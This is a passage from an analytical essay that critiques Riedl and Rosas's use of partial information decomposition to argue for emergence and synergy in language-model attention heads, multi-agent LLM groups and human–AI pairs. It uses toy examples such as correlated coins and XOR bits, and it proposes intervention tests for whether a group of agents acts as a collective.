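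That case is the two-bit copy again. BROJA assigns no synergy to the copy, so BROJA lacks the property that the proof requires. A researcher therefore has to either accept that the two coins are emergent or give up the guarantee that a positive $\Psi$ shows emergence.

What counts as emergent also depends on the choice of parts. The same coins can be described by the first coin's face and whether the two coins match. The match is then one of the parts, so it is no longer emergent, but the second coin's face is, because working it out requires both parts. Rosas and colleagues accept that emergence is always relative to a choice of parts, and suggest that a system that shows it under every reasonable choice may have a stronger kind. The coins would meet that condition too, since every way of dividing their state into two independent bits leaves a third bit that is emergent.

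An earlier theory by Hoel and colleagues does not count the coins as emergent. It requires a stronger link between the macro signal's present and future than between those of the complete state, with all possible states treated as equally likely. The match carries 1 bit forward, while the complete state carries 2. Rosas and colleagues object that this method may count transitions a system never makes, and that it needs exact knowledge of how the parts behave. Neither objection applies to the coins, so here the two theories agree on the data but define emergence differently.

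### Replies to the alternatives

Riedl and Rosas consider the objection that simpler measures, such as mutual information, would be enough. They reply that these measures mix synergy with redundancy, and that PID is useful mainly for understanding what the simpler tests capture.

But in some cases researchers can tell whether there is synergy from mutual information alone. They need a redundancy function only in the other cases, which are also where different redundancy functions give different results.

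Riedl and Rosas reply similarly to people who prefer O-information, saying that researchers need the concepts of synergy and redundancy whichever measure they calculate. This is a good reason to use the concepts, but it doesn't show that any particular system is emergent.

Causal abstraction, a more serious alternative, tests whether a simpler, high-level model correctly predicts what a system does when researchers change its internal states. Riedl and Rosas object that neither causal abstraction nor the other frameworks they discuss can classify an interaction as redundant or synergistic relative to a target. They consider this classification essential to claims about emergence, but it is essential only if emergence means irreducibility in PID's sense.

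Interventions seem more useful than measured synergy for finding out whether parts form a collective. Turning over one of the two coins never affects the other, which shows that nothing connects them. In their own guidelines, Riedl and Rosas warn that synergy in observed data differs from synergy under intervention, and that high-order behaviour does not imply a high-order mechanism.

Another objection is that attention heads, teams of agents and human–AI pairs are different phenomena. Riedl and Rosas accept that the mechanisms differ, but argue that the systems process information in similar ways and that whether their predictions succeed will settle the objection. One prediction is that text from people with good theory of mind will activate a language model's synergistic core more strongly.

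Another prediction is that models will do worse on tasks that require them to combine more separately informative facts, even if people don't find those tasks harder. The example given is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to get there.

If these predictions succeed, they will show that PID is useful at several scales, but not that it measures the same phenomenon at each. The variable is the size of a head's output in one case, a guess in a game in another, and a person's answer to a question in a third.

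### The human–AI argument

In their human–AI case, Riedl and Rosas try to establish synergy from behaviour, without first calculating a decomposition. They draw on *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025), which analysed how 667 people answered reasoning questions with and without a language model. Its statistical method estimates each question's difficulty and gives each person separate scores for working alone and working with AI. Riedl and Weidmann report that GPT-4o (2024) raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama 3.1 8B (2024), a weaker model, by 23.

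These gains are relative to people working alone, so someone could achieve them by copying a good model's answers. A stricter performance-based definition requires the pair to beat both the person and the AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) discusses a review by Vaccaro and colleagues that found negative human–AI synergy in this sense. Synergy can't be negative in a non-negative PID, so a pair can have positive PID synergy while performing worse than one of its members.

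Riedl and Rosas divide the information that the human and the AI carry about the outcome into the usual four parts. They then try to show that three of them can't explain the improvement.

| Alternative to synergy | Reason for excluding it |
|---|---|
| Unique human information | Solo and collaborative ability are statistically distinct, and people improve on questions that neither they nor the AI could solve alone. |
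| Unique AI information | People improve on questions that the AI can't solve alone, where it supposedly carries almost no information. |
| Redundant information | Redundancy can't exceed the information the person carries alone, which supposedly approaches zero on hard questions. |

They conclude that the remaining improvement must be synergy. But failing a question doesn't mean carrying no information about the outcome.

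Suppose the AI's variable records whether it gets a question right alone. On questions it always gets wrong, this variable never changes, so it can't contribute unique information or synergy. If the person also always gets these questions wrong alone, the two variables together carry 0 bits about the outcome, however much working together raises the success rate.

Suppose instead that the AI's variable is what it says in the conversation. This does vary, but it can be informative even when the AI's answer is wrong. For example, the AI might give the right formula and then make an arithmetic mistake, which the person corrects. The AI's information is then not close to zero, so the argument no longer excludes unique AI information.

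An AI's solo performance also appears to be a poor guide to its contribution. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) turned 396 questions from MMLU, a standard benchmark, into conversations between users and two language models. The models' accuracy when working alone did not predict how accurate people were when using them.

Riedl and Rosas also argue that the benefit of AI disappears when a person's theory of mind is zero, and they interpret this as a sign that the benefit requires both parties. The estimated benefit for such a person is −0.07, but the interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70, so it doesn't rule out a substantial benefit. Even if the benefit did disappear, that wouldn't distinguish synergy from unique AI information, because getting information that only the AI has can also require skill at asking for it.

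Another of their results makes the pair look more like a person using a tool well than like two parts of one agent. The benefit depends on a person's general ability to work with AI, and allowing it to vary with each combination of user and difficulty doesn't improve the predictions. Riedl and Rosas take this to mean that the person adapts to the AI but the AI doesn't adapt in return.

They mention that the same study also calculated a formal PID and found synergy credibly above zero. This could be better evidence than the bounding argument, but they don't say how much synergy it found or which redundancy function it used.

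### Knowledge that an AI draws out

The AI may only be helping people remember what they already know. Riedl and Rosas reply that this is synergy by definition, because the knowledge appears only when the person and the AI interact, and not in the person's solo answers or the AI's output.

A small example shows that this doesn't follow. A person knows the answer to a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely. The person says "yes" if the answer is yes and the AI gives a reminder, and "no" otherwise, so without the AI the person always says "no". The target is what the person says when the AI is available.

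| Human variable | AI's reminder | Total information (bits) | Synergy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo answer | Always given | 0 | 0 |
| Solo answer | Given half the time | 0.311, all unique to the AI | 0 |
| What the person knows | Always given | 1, all unique to the person | 0 |
| What the person knows | Given half the time | 0.811 | 0.189 to 0.5 |

If the human variable is the solo answer, as in Riedl and Rosas's argument, there is no synergy. Information missing from each of two variables may also be missing from the pair. Here the information is in the person's memory, which neither variable records.

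Synergy appears only in the last row, which has the same structure as the AND gate. The synergy shows that what the person says depends on both the memory and the reminder, but the pair hasn't produced any new knowledge. So drawing out knowledge can produce synergy even when the pair knows nothing the person didn't already know.

### Groups that overlap

If synergy identified a collective agent, we would expect it to show which parts belong to that agent. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are independent fair bits, and the two outcomes are $A$ XOR $B$ and $B$ XOR $C$. No single bit carries any information about either outcome or about the two together, so all the information the bits carry about the outcomes is synergistic.

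| Target | $\{A,B\}$ | $\{B,C\}$ | $\{A,C\}$ | $\{A,B,C\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ XOR $B$ | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| $B$ XOR $C$ | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Both outcomes | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

The synergistic pair is $\{A,B\}$ for the first outcome and $\{B,C\}$ for the second, so $B belongs to both pairs. If the target is both outcomes together, even $A$ and $C$ are synergistic, because the two outcomes together determine whether $A$ and $C$ differ.

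The researcher's choice of target determines the group, even if we require the smallest group that carries all the information about the target. This rule selects $\{A,B\}$ for the first outcome, $\{B,C\}$ for the second and all three bits for both together. With ten independent bits, there are 1,013 groups of two or more, and each has 1 bit of synergy about whether it contains an odd number of ones.

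Two overlapping groups can both be collective agents, since a person can sit on two committees. But we can identify a committee by its members, rules and decisions, without any calculation. The bits have nothing comparable, and it would be strange to say that a new agent appears whenever someone defines another outcome.

Brain data suggest that this problem also arises outside toy examples. *Multivariate information theory uncovers synergistic subsystems of the human cerebral cortex* found that synergistic subsystems are widespread, and that highly synergistic ones typically sit between the brain's standard networks instead of matching them. Since there are many such subsystems and a limited number of regions, some subsystems presumably overlap. The study used O-information, which has no target variable, so choosing a single outcome wouldn't help decide between them.

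### From synergy to agency

Riedl warns against taking synergy in groups of language models as evidence of sophisticated cognition or consciousness. On this view, synergy is a structural property of how parts relate to a whole, and it also arises in simple systems such as models of contagion. The word "agent" doesn't imply much in this literature either. In an earlier paper on self-organisation, Rosas and colleagues use it for any part of a system, including one coordinate of a single object's movement.

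But Riedl also describes groups with the theory-of-mind prompt as operating as an "integrated, goal-directed unit", which synergy can't establish. The coins in separate rooms have synergy even though they have no goal. Two agents with fixed roles can also achieve a shared goal perfectly without any synergy.

A more direct test would be to disturb the group and see whether it still reaches its goal. In the number-guessing game, researchers could replace one agent with a program that always guesses 20, then check whether the others bring the total back to the target. Agents that only react to the feedback, such as by lowering their guesses after hearing "too high", would also compensate to some extent, so researchers should compare the real groups with simulated agents of this kind. If the real groups recovered no better, there would be little reason to attribute the goal to the group as well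 as to its members.
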